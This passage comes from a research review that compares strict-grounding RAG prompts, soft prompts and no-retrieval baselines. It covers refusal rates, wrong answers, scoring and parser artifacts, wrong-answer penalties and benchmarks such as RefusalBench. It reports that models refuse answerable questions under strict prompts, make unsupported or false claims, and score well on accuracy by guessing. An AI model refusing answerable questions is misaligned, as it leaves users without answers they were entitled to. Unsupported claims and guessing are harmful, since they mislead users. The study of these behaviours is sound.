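| None | 0% | 21.7% | 78.3% |
| Ten irrelevant | 35.5% | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Adding ten irrelevant passages cut the share of right answers by about 64 percentage points. Refusals account for a little over half of that drop, and extra wrong answers account for the rest. Replacing one irrelevant passage with a relevant one eliminated the refusals and nearly all the wrong answers, so the length of the prompt didn't cause the drop. The model could find a useful passage among ten, but when there was none, it often failed to answer from its own knowledge.

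*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) reports similar losses for the same family of models. It selects questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answers correctly without documents, then tests them again with passages in the prompt. On three datasets whose questions require several facts, the model still answered 48.8% (HotpotQA), 41.2% (2WikiMultiHopQA) and 20.8% (MuSiQue) of these questions correctly when some of the passages were irrelevant. On another dataset, ExplainPE, it answered 83.6% correctly with irrelevant passages. These scores don't distinguish refusals from errors. They also exaggerate the harm, because selecting only questions the model had answered correctly, even by luck, sets the closed-book score at 100% and excludes every question that the documents could have helped with.

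Before the recent work on refusals, researchers had already seen poor retrieval do worse than none. In *Automated Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Task-Specific Exam Generation*, Guinet, Omidvar-Tehrani and colleagues (2024) had a language model write multiple-choice exams from collections of documents. One exam was on troubleshooting Amazon's cloud service. The table shows how each model scored on this exam with no retrieval, with the weakest retriever and with a stronger one called MultiQA. Each score is the model's best across three versions of the prompt.

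| Model | No retrieval | Weakest retriever | MultiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.2% | 45.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.4% | 44.6% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0% | 55.4% | 72.6% |

The models couldn't decline to answer in this test, because Guinet and colleagues counted the option with the highest length-adjusted probability as each model's answer. The weak retriever must therefore have lowered scores by raising the probability the models gave to wrong options. A soft prompt would not prevent this kind of loss.

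The same weak retriever raised all three models' scores on two of the other exams, one based on research abstracts and the other on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Poor passages did the most damage where the model scored highest without documents. Llama 2 70B lost 7.6 points on the cloud exam, where it scored 63.0% without documents, and gained 15.3 on the StackExchange exam, where it scored only 38.2% without them.

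### Searching again instead of declining

A system that finds too little in its first search can look further before declining to answer, as Fischer and colleagues' full system does. With Qwen3.8-27B and web access, it attempted 184 questions and got 174 right, for an overall accuracy of 0.874. Restricted to the local collection, it attempted 144 and got 132 right, for an overall accuracy of 0.663.

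The local version declined 27.6% of the questions, about seven times as many as the model with no documents, and still beat it by 0.276. A model can decline often and still have high accuracy if its remaining attempts are much better. Precision on attempts was 0.917 for the local version and 0.403 for the model with no documents. With five abstracts, the model declined even more often but gained almost no precision.

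Many of the local version's refusals were due to missing evidence, not excessive caution. It left 55 questions unanswered, and with web access the system answered 41 of them correctly. The improvement can't be credited to repeated searching alone, because the full system also reads more text and has to quote a supporting sentence. The system also takes longer, averaging 157 seconds per question with web access and 96 seconds without it, compared with 8 seconds for the model alone.

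### Documents that made models answer more often

Retrieval doesn't always make a model decline to answer more often. Thakur and colleagues ran their Minecraft questions on 27 models in 40 configurations, testing some models both with and without extended reasoning. The models could use both the retrieved text and their memory. On the answerable questions, retrieving five passages raised average accuracy from 24.3% to 68.5%. In 33 of the 40 configurations, models with retrieval attempted more of the answerable questions and declined more of the unanswerable ones than they did without documents.

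In this test, unlike in Fasolino's, the retriever usually found the passage the models needed, and the models knew little about the subject, so they had few correct answers to lose. But when Thakur and colleagues tried a strict prompt from another benchmark, which restricts the model to the supplied context, it still caused the models to decline many of the answerable questions.

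## How much of the gap comes from the way answers are tested and scored?

When a strict prompt makes a model decline a question it could have answered from memory, the user loses an answer. But the reported gap between strict grounding and the no-retrieval baseline also depends on how researchers worded the two prompts, extracted the answers and scored refusals. Nobody has worked out how much of the gap these choices explain overall. In one study, by Canedo, they were enough to reverse a result, and Canedo retracted the finding.

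### A grounding instruction with nothing to ground in

Canedo tested six models on 125 questions about entities in Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object (for example, Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea). The models were GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer the latest but are stronger than the models in most of the comparisons so far. Each question came with a database query that produces its answer, and Canedo used this query, not a retriever, to build a set of 50 triples. Some of the triples formed the chain of facts leading to the answer, and the rest were true facts about nearby entities.

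To test the instruction by itself, Canedo kept the strict prompt, which tells the model to use only the provided facts, but replaced the triples with the sentence "No facts are available." The average token F1 across 750 answers was 0.035, compared with 0.299 on the same questions for a prompt without the restriction. A reworded strict prompt scored 0.019, so the low score doesn't depend on one particular wording. The models could answer a fair number of the questions from their own knowledge, but the instruction suppressed nearly all of those answers.

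The difference of 0.264 is the largest effect in the study, but it doesn't measure how much strict grounding hurts answers in a working system, where the retriever normally returns something. The effect matters because researchers can easily introduce it into a comparison without noticing.

### The finding that Canedo retracted

Canedo's first comparison changed the instruction and the facts at the same time. Models that had the facts got a strict prompt telling them to use only those facts, while models without the facts got an unrestricted prompt. Each choice seems sensible on its own, because the strict prompt is meant to make a model read the facts and has nothing to refer to when they are removed.

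The table shows how the apparent effect of the facts changes with the baseline. Canedo gives the unrestricted score for four-step questions, and the other three follow from published differences. All figures are token F1, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Reasoning steps | Facts, strict | No facts, strict | No facts, unrestricted | Effect of facts, strict baseline | Effect of facts, unrestricted baseline |
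|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (46 questions) | 0.823 | 0.014 | 0.172 | +0.809 | +0.651 |
| 2 (36 questions) | 0.567 | 0.046 | 0.307 | +0.521 | +0.260 |
| 3 (29 questions) | 0.311 | 0.044 | 0.394 | +0.268 | −0.082 |
| 4 (12 questions) | 0.208 | 0.061 | 0.545 | +0.147 | −0.338 |

Compared with the unrestricted baseline, facts seem to help with short chains of reasoning and hurt longer ones. Canedo first took this as evidence that facts written out as text interfere with multi-step reasoning. The harm disappears when both conditions use the strict prompt. The gains at one, two and three steps are statistically significant (p < 0.001). The gain at four steps is inconclusive (p = 0.109), because seven of the 12 questions showed no benefit and the average falls to +0.028 without the two largest gains.

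The matched comparison also has a weakness. A strict model with no facts scores close to zero by design, so almost any useful fact will raise its score. The comparison shows that facts help a model that may use nothing else, but not whether that model does better than one answering freely from memory. A developer choosing between a strict RAG system and a plain chatbot needs the unrestricted baseline. The loss of 0.338 at four steps is a real difference between those two setups on the 12 questions, but it was a mistake to attribute it to the facts.

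A likelier cause is that many of the fact sets lacked the answer. For "Where is the poet Alexander Pope buried?", the program that matched names to database entries picked the wrong Alexander, and the set contained triples about Alexander von Humboldt, Jenson Button and Alex Salmond. The facts included the full answer for all 46 one-step questions but for only four of the 12 four-step questions. A strict model should decline when the answer is missing. All the one- and two-step questions also came from one dataset and all the longer ones from another, on which the models scored higher without facts (0.427, against 0.231). The results by number of steps may therefore reflect differences between the datasets.

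The same caution applies to the losses reported by Fasolino and by Elchafei and colleagues, because their baselines could also answer from memory. Those results show which setup scored higher, but not that documents harm a model.

Canedo's retraction leaves open whether facts can sometimes hurt. When the models had facts and a permissive prompt that also let them use their own knowledge, they scored higher than the unrestricted baseline at one and two steps (+0.699 and +0.234), showed no clear difference at three, and scored lower at four (−0.120, p = 0.006). But the prompts again differed, because the baseline asked the models to answer to the best of their knowledge, while the permissive prompt told them to combine that knowledge with the information provided. Canedo attributes the baseline score of 0.299 to the permissive prompt in the introduction, but later explains that it came from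 the separate baseline prompt. Canedo never ran the permissive prompt without facts, so the loss at four steps could come from the facts or the wording. It could also be chance, since that group had only 12 questions.

### A result that changes sign with the parser

Canedo also tested the more practical question of how much the strict instruction hurts answers when the text contains the right facts, but concluded that the scoring program couldn't measure this.

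The strict prompt requires a line beginning with "Answer:", followed by the facts used. The permissive prompt sets no format, so the models mostly replied in prose. The scoring program looks for the "Answer:" line. If it finds none, a fallback routine tries to extract the answer from the free text. The fallback recovered answers in 76 cases, all under the permissive prompt. It raised the permissive average F1 by 0.085 and left the strict average unchanged.

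| Scoring of the same answers | Cost of the strict instruction (permissive F1 minus strict F1) | 95% confidence interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fallback | +0.045 | +0.007 to +0.075 | 0.005 |
| Without the fallback | −0.039 | −0.079 to −0.007 | 0.041 |

Strict grounding appears to lower scores with the fallback and raise them without it. Both results are statistically significant, which makes chance variation between questions an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out a scorer that treats the two conditions differently. Adding questions would only make the two contradictory estimates more precise. Four results in earlier drafts of the paper depended on this comparison.

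Removing the fallback weakens the evidence that strict grounding hurts by keeping models from using their own knowledge. With the fallback, the strict instruction lowered scores by 0.127 on questions the models could mostly answer unaided and made almost no difference on those they couldn't (a gain of 0.012). Without the fallback, the loss on the first group shrinks to 0.024, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the gain on the second grows to 0.090. The strict instruction still compares worse where the models knew more, but the data no longer show that it hurt there. The explanation may be correct, and Fasolino's eight lost questions fit it, but Canedo's experiment doesn't confirm it. The no-facts comparison (0.035 against 0.299) is unaffected because the fallback recovered no answers in either condition.

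Other studies have found that extraction rules can affect scores more than most of the differences researchers want to measure. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) scored one set of Qwen3-8B's answers to 1,319 grade-school math problems with three rules. Accuracy was 90.37% when the rule took the last number in each answer, 87.87% when it took the number after a set marker, and 54.59% when it searched for certain phrases and equals signs. *AB-RAG* (2026), a study of question answering with retrieval, gives examples of answers that were correct in substance but failed an exact-match test because they included more than the reference answer. Exact matching lowers the score of whichever policy produces longer replies, which was soft grounding in the Sugar Bowl example.

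High overall accuracy in the scorer doesn't rule the problem out. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that researchers usually check a scorer with one pooled figure, although they report a difference between conditions. Suppose a strict and a soft system each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the scorer's only errors are rejecting six of the correct soft answers. The scorer is right on 194 of 200 answers, or 97%, yet it gives strict grounding a false six-point lead, as large as the gap in Fasolino's study.

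Output limits can also make a model look as if it failed to answer. In Canedo's study, 971 calls to the two OpenAI models returned no visible text because the models used up their 2,048-token limit on reasoning before they wrote an answer. Canedo reran those calls with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

### A comparison that separates the causes

To separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text, researchers need to run each prompt both with and without the text. Canedo's results cover three of these four combinations.

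| Prompt | Correct facts | No facts |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.579 | 0.035 |
| Permissive | 0.627 | Not run |

The difference across a row shows how much the text helps under one policy. If it is negative in the permissive row, the text is making the model lose answers it knew. The difference within the first column shows how much the strict instruction lowers the score when the model has text. In Canedo's data that difference is +0.045, which is unreliable because of the parser problem (the table's strict figure covers more runs, so it gives 0.048). The strict prompt without text would be useless as a product and serves only as a control. A study meant to help developers decide whether to use RAG at all should add a fifth condition, the plain question on its own.

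All the prompts should also use the same output format. The evidence list in Canedo's strict prompt can affect scores by itself. Asking for the evidence before the answer instead of after it lowered F1 by 0.021. Canedo therefore recommends varying the restriction and the evidence list independently, and checking the scorer on held-out answers in both styles. The option to decline should also be varied independently. Elchafei and colleagues introduced it in the same prompt as the ban on memory, so their results can't separate the effects of the two.

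A fair comparison also needs every condition to cover the same questions. In another of Canedo's experiments, models given 25 triples seemed to do much better than models given only the chain leading to the answer, scoring 0.737 against 0.591. But the 25-triple condition had run on only 77 questions, which were easier than average. On those same questions, models given only the chain scored 0.752, slightly more than those given 25 triples.

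Multiple-choice questions avoid the parsing problem. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) used 959 questions with five options each, the last of which was "Insufficient information", and models could reply only with a single letter. In the six open-weight models tested, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters, a grounding instruction lowered accuracy even when the context stated the correct answer. The instruction told models to use only context that applied to the question and to abstain otherwise, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the restriction from that of the advice to abstain. The instruction also reduced the number of wrong answers, mainly by making models abstain more, so Wang and colleagues recommend reporting correct, misled and abstention rates together.

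A single accuracy figure can miss changes in how often a model correctly declines unanswerable questions. In Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft results, Qwen3.5 27B's accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly, from 77.2% to 78.5%, when it could search repeatedly instead of once. But the share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined fell from 36.0% to 19.7%.

Some replies are hard to classify even with separate categories. In the copper horse armor example, the model claimed that the item didn't exist. Denials like this made up 32.4% of responses to the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 13.8% with a single search. They are false, because the items do exist, but they score zero on Thakur and colleagues' accuracy measure for these questions, the same as an honest "I don't know". Counting them as errors rather than refusals would leave accuracy unchanged but greatly lower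 a score that penalizes wrong answers.

### The wrong-answer penalty

A simple way to include the harm of wrong answers is to subtract them from the score with a weight λ (lambda):

score = share correct − λ × share wrong

A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and an abstention scores 0. If λ is 0, the score is ordinary accuracy. An answer with probability p of being right adds p − λ(1 − p) to the expected score, so answering raises the expected score only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a λ of 1, 75% for 3 and 90% for 9.

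Applied to Fischer and colleagues' results for Qwen3.8-27B, the formula changes which condition wins.

| Documents | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.387 | 0.573 | 0.040 | 0.39 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Five | 0.211 | 0.291 | 0.498 | 0.21 | 0.07 | −0.08 |

The scores are equal when 0.387 − 0.573λ = 0.211 − 0.291λ, or when λ = 0.176/0.282, about 0.62. The model scores higher with no documents below that value and with five documents above it. The documents therefore helped for a user who thinks a wrong answer does at least two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

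However, answering with five documents scores better than both answering without documents and declining every question only when λ is between 0.62 and 0.73. The score without documents falls below zero at a λ of about 0.68, and the score with five documents at about 0.73. Above 0.73, declining every question would beat both. Fischer and colleagues' full system, which answered 87.4% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly, keeps a positive score until λ reaches about 17.

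The break-even point is also imprecise. Two identical runs without documents, a day apart, differed in accuracy by 0.035. Changing that share of answers from correct to wrong, or from wrong to correct, would put the break-even point anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.85.

The same calculation works for any change that reduces both correct and wrong answers. The break-even λ is the number of correct answers lost divided by the number of wrong answers avoided.

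| Change | Correct answers lost (points) | Wrong answers avoided (points) | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B: five abstracts instead of none | 17.6 | 28.2 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B: five abstracts instead of none | 21.1 | 27.2 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: Fasolino's strict RAG instead of no documents | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B: Kachuee and colleagues' prompt with stress on "I don't know" instead of without | 6.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |

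A low break-even value means that most of the answers the model stopped giving were wrong, so even a user who only mildly dislikes errors benefits from the change. The value can be low even if the model is bad at choosing which questions to decline. Most of the model's answers to Fischer and colleagues' hard questions were wrong to begin with, so declining questions at random would also have removed more wrong answers than correct ones.

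Researchers rarely state which penalty they assume. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026), which tests a method for choosing between retrieved text and memory, scores a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −1, so its λ is 1. Most of the studies discussed so far report accuracy or F1, which set λ to 0 and therefore favor the no-retrieval baseline whenever strict grounding mainly adds refusals.

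### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The problem extends well beyond RAG. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They argue that such scoring encourages models to guess, because accuracy metrics never penalize a guess and developers use benchmark scores to choose training data and methods.

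One example comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Without documents, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini is better by the break-even formula for any λ above about 0.08.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, while o4-mini scored 20.2%. o4-mini's original lead had therefore come from guessing more often. A no-retrieval baseline can have the same advantage over a strict system, particularly on questions with few possible answers. Researchers could measure how much of the baseline's lead comes from guessing by giving both systems the same option to decline, or by telling both to guess.

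Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They tested this with a safeguard that has a model answer twice and abstain if the answers are inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring, with no rule stated, the safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, but raised its score at a penalty of λ = 1 from 0.05 to 0.28. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard no longer lowered accuracy (0.50 without it, 0.51 with it) and still raised the λ = 1 score, from 0.18 to 0.30. At zero penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining.

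Strict and soft prompts could state the penalty for a wrong answer in the same way. Comparing them would then show which policy serves a given user better, rather than which prompt makes the model more cautious. But as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, real users rarely say how much a wrong answer would harm them.

### Scoring support instead of correctness

Developers who care mainly about whether the documents support an answer need a measure of that rather than of accuracy. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark introduced by Jacovi and colleagues, provides one. Cheng and colleagues updated it to use GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges. Each judge passes a response only if the document supports every claim that needs support.

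A model's accuracy on factual questions without documents is a poor guide to how well it will follow a strict grounding instruction. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 were almost equally accurate on such questions but scored 36.2% and 69.6% on FACTS Grounding. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the factual questions but five points lower on grounding.

However, the automatic judges make many errors. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses. The published rates imply that about 252 responses were supported and 68 were not, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the unsupported responses and failed 42 of the supported ones. By the same rates, GPT-5 passed fewer unsupported responses (22) but failed more supported ones (69). A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the human raters 79% of the time, more often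 than Gemini (76%) or GPT-5 (72%), but it would not have found any unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported responses.

Errors of this size are unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points between two models, but they could easily produce a gap of a few points between two prompts. Format can also distort these scores. Canedo's automatic check of cited facts initially gave one notation a faithfulness score of 0.686 because it didn't recognize correct citations in that notation. The score rose to 0.839 after Canedo fixed the check. FACTS Grounding also has no soft or closed-book condition for the same requests, so it measures how well models follow a strict instruction, but not how many correct answers they lose by following it.

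## What happens when the retrieved text does not contain the answer?

To study how models behave when the retrieved text lacks the answer, researchers first need a way to tell whether a text contains enough information to answer the question.

### When a text is sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient for a question if and only if the information in the text supports a plausible answer. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about someone's birthplace, but it doesn't have to be true. For example, an invented paragraph that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome is sufficient for the question of which city the tower is in. Because the definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, a system can apply it before generating anything.

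The text must also let the reader infer the answer without guessing. "Bob's mother was born in New York" is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

To label cases automatically, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a question, a text and one worked example, and asked whether the text was sufficient to answer the question. The model's labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, compared with 81% for labels based on whether the reference answer appears in the text.

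It is harder to judge whether a text is sufficient to answer a question when it only just falls short. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) compared sufficient cases with near misses, in which one necessary passage was missing or the question asked for something the passage didn't mention. A frontier model judging sufficiency ranked the sufficient case above the near miss 78.4% of the time on average, with ties counted as half. Chance would be 50%.

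Joren and colleagues' rater often labeled the text insufficient, even in standard test datasets. It did so for 55.4% of questions in Musique, where each question needs two to four facts and comes with 20 passages, and for about 56% in HotpotQA with five retrieved passages. The share was only 22.6% for FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts for which people had picked supporting web pages.

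Missing text still lowers the scores of recent models. *VELD-QA* (2026), a test on long visual documents, compares answers based on three retrieved pages with answers based on exactly the right pages. When the retriever missed a needed page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 35 to 39 points lower than they did with the right pages. When it found all of them, they scored only 1.9 to 4.2 points lower. Sufficient text doesn't guarantee a correct answer, however. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points even with every needed page present.

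### Correct answers from insufficient text

Joren and colleagues tested several models from 2024. Each cell of the table shows the percentage of questions a model answered correctly, first when the text was sufficient and then when it was insufficient.

| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
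| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues report that the leading models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was insufficient. They read through such answers to see how the models could have got them right.

Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" has only two possible answers, and so does a question about which of two bands has more members.

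In other cases, the model supplied a missing fact from memory. One question asks which role the star of *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text lists actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the model has to combine the text with what it already knows.

A model can also choose the right interpretation of an ambiguous question. For example, one question asks for the spouse of a cast member of *King of the Mountain* without naming the cast member, and the retrieved text lists many of them. Sometimes the retrieved text makes the intended meaning clearer without giving the answer.

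Finally, the model may have been able to answer without the documents, as in the Kaepernick example. Joren and colleagues believe this explains most of the correct answers, although they don't count the cases of each type. GPT-4o answered 48.0% of HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents. But when the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer without documents, the models still got some of the rest right with insufficient text, so incomplete text can help too.

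Rater errors can explain only a small part of the result. On the human-labelled cases, the rater labelled 6.5% of the sufficient texts as insufficient. If it made this error at the same rate on Musique, only about 5% of the texts it labelled insufficient would actually be sufficient.

### Wrong answers and fewer refusals

Models also gave many wrong answers when the text was insufficient. The next table covers the 52 human-labelled cases of this kind. Its last column gives the wrong-answer penalty λ above which the model would have scored better by declining every question.

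| Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 0.28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 0.24 |

Joren and colleagues chose these questions to be hard, which probably explains why the models got a smaller share right than in the larger datasets. For every model except GPT-4o, answering was worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer was less than half the benefit of a right one.

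Joren and colleagues report that models declined to answer less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. The researchers suggest that having any context may make a model more confident and therefore more likely to give a wrong answer instead of declining.

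These drops are weaker evidence of harm than they seem. Gemini's 100% matches its result on FreshQA, where many answers change over time. A model has good reason to decline such questions without documents, and documents usually give it what it needs to answer them. Claude's 52% is also hard to reconcile with the first table, where it answered about 64% of FreshQA questions correctly with documents and so can have declined at most 36%. On Musique and HotpotQA, its accuracy and a 52% decline rate would also add up to more than 100%. The 52% may cover only questions with insufficient text, in which case it isn't comparable with the 84.1%.

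Mistral 7B, a smaller model, allows a cleaner comparison because its prompts with and without documents both included an instruction to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. On Musique, documents lowered its refusals from 29.8% to 11.8% and its wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%, and raised its correct answers from 6.6% to 28.8%. On HotpotQA, documents raised its refusals slightly, from 7.6% to 9.2%. These averages combine cases with sufficient and insufficient text, so wrong answers could still have risen where the text was insufficient.

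*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", have no definite answer. With a search tool, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of unanswerable questions they correctly declined fell from 53.6% to 47.7%. The last two figures are averages of the published results for each model; the paper's own average without search is 54.7%.

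One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of that fall. Its rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%, while the average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. The rates for two large models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, barely changed. The test also differs from ordinary retrieval failure, because no document could answer these questions. Still, the results suggest that the loss of caution depends heavily on the model.

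### Why strict prompts gave the opposite result

Fasolino's Llama 3.1 8B declined every question when it received off-topic passages, whereas Joren and colleagues' models often answered even when the retrieved text was insufficient. The two results are compatible because the instructions differed. Both prompts restricted the models to the retrieved text, but Joren and colleagues' prompt required them to end with "The answer is:" and didn't mention declining. A strict policy also tells the model to decline when the text lacks the answer. Without that instruction, Joren and colleagues' models often behaved as if they had a soft policy.

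Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, directly measured the effect of telling a model to answer only from the reference material and to say so when the material didn't cover part of a question. Each question had three parts, and the material usually covered only one or two. For example, a user asks whether they must pay the UK's immigration health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether their family is covered. The basic prompt supplied the material without saying how to use it, and a second version added the instruction in one sentence.

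| Model | Prompt | Claims on uncovered parts | Covered parts left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Basic | 71% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With added sentence | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Basic | 90% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With added sentence | 6% | 7% |

One sentence eliminated nearly all the unsupported claims about uncovered parts. Haiku did not refuse more often as a result, but Llama began to leave some covered parts unanswered. The test has only 30 cases, but a stricter judge model found almost the same effect, with the rate of unsupported claims falling from 85% to 2% for Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

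The judges disagreed more about the parts the material covered. With the added sentence, the models sometimes overstated the material. For example, one answer turned "many job sites prohibit bots" into an unqualified "No". The original judge found unsupported additions in 2% of Haiku's covered parts and 8% of Llama's, while the stricter judge found them in 17% and 19%.

Mohammadi's sentence combines the ban on memory with the instruction to admit gaps, so it can't show which matters more. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) comes closer to separating them. Three small models had to fill in a form that included a choice between "answer" and "abstain". The basic prompt restricted them to the context but didn't say when to abstain. When none of the five passages contained the answer, the models attempted at most 3.6% of questions in five of the six combinations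 of model and dataset, and 26.7% in the sixth. An explicit rule to abstain when the information was insufficient lowered this to 1% or less in every combination.

Setiawan's results suggest that a visible option to decline is often enough to get a model to decline. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) similarly found that, on medical questions, an explicit abstention option increased abstention far more than altering the input did.

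Setiawan's explicit rule also lowered the share of questions attempted when the passages did contain the answer, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Of the answers lost this way, 45.8% had been correct and 54.2% wrong, so losing them is a net benefit only if λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, is above about 0.85.

### Near misses

Telling a model to decline to answer works less well when the passages nearly contain the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. In one example of a near miss, the question is when the director of *Parasite* was born. The passages name him as Bong Joon-ho and mention an award for the film, but they don't give his year of birth.

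The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the cases where the retrieved text was insufficient and declined between 0.3% and 29.7% of the cases where it was sufficient. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, answered 48.7% of the insufficient cases and declined 11.7% of the sufficient ones. Phi-4 answered the fewest insufficient cases (40.0%) but declined 18.3% of the sufficient ones.

Model size doesn't explain the contrast with Setiawan's near-total refusals, since Setiawan's models had at most 8 billion parameters. More likely, the results differed because Setiawan removed every passage that supported the answer, while Chen and colleagues often left part of the evidence in place. Setiawan's form, which forced an explicit choice, may also have increased refusals. Neither study tested these explanations.

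A model's own knowledge can make it even harder for the model to decline. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models declined when a passage was incomplete, but they often made up answers when the question seemed answerable from general knowledge. Some models, particularly small ones such as Llama 3.1 8B, also declined when the passages were sufficient.

### RefusalBench

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, tested whether models decline in the right cases and for the right reason. They started with 100 questions that all the leading models they tested could answer from a single passage, and another 100 with ten passages each. Language models then introduced a flaw into the question or the text. There are six kinds of flaw:

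- The wording is ambiguous.
- The text contradicts itself.
- A necessary fact is missing.
- The question assumes something false.
- The text has the wrong level of detail, such as two individual salaries when the question asks for a company average.
- The question asks for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle.

Each flaw comes in three strengths. A mild flaw leaves the question answerable, while a medium or severe one should lead the model to decline. Four language models checked every altered question, and the researchers kept only the questions that passed all four checks. This produced 1,600 questions with a single passage and 1,506 with several. A human expert approved 93.1% of a sample from the first set and 88.3% of a sample from the second.

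The prompt is strict, telling the model to use only the passages and, if they don't allow a faithful answer, to reply with a code for the type of flaw. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable questions for which the model declines and gives the right code.

No leading model exceeded 80% on both answering and refusing. With one passage, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, 73.0%, and answered 57.7% of the answerable questions correctly. With ten passages, its refusal accuracy fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest, 47.4%. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason longer before replying raised its single-passage refusal accuracy by less than one point.

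These scores understate how often the models declined when they should have, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure. The error rates below ignore the codes and show how often each model wrongly answered or wrongly declined the single-passage questions.

| Model | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.3% | 62.8% |
| Claude models | about 11% | 32–42% |
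| o4-mini | 21.5% | 17.8% |

GPT-4o rarely answered without support, but it declined most of the questions it should have answered. OpenAI's o4-mini made these two errors about equally often. With ten passages, Amazon's Nova Premier answered 53.7% of the unanswerable questions, so some models did often answer without support when given more text.

Models did best when a fact was missing. On single-passage questions of this kind, they declined with the right code in 76% to 98% of cases. They did worst when the flaw was the wrong level of detail, where the best score was 31.1%. The gap is partly due to models tending to use "missing information" as a default code. Claude Sonnet 4 gave that code for half of the medium-strength questions with the wrong level of detail. In those cases it still declined, so a user would not have received an unsupported answer.

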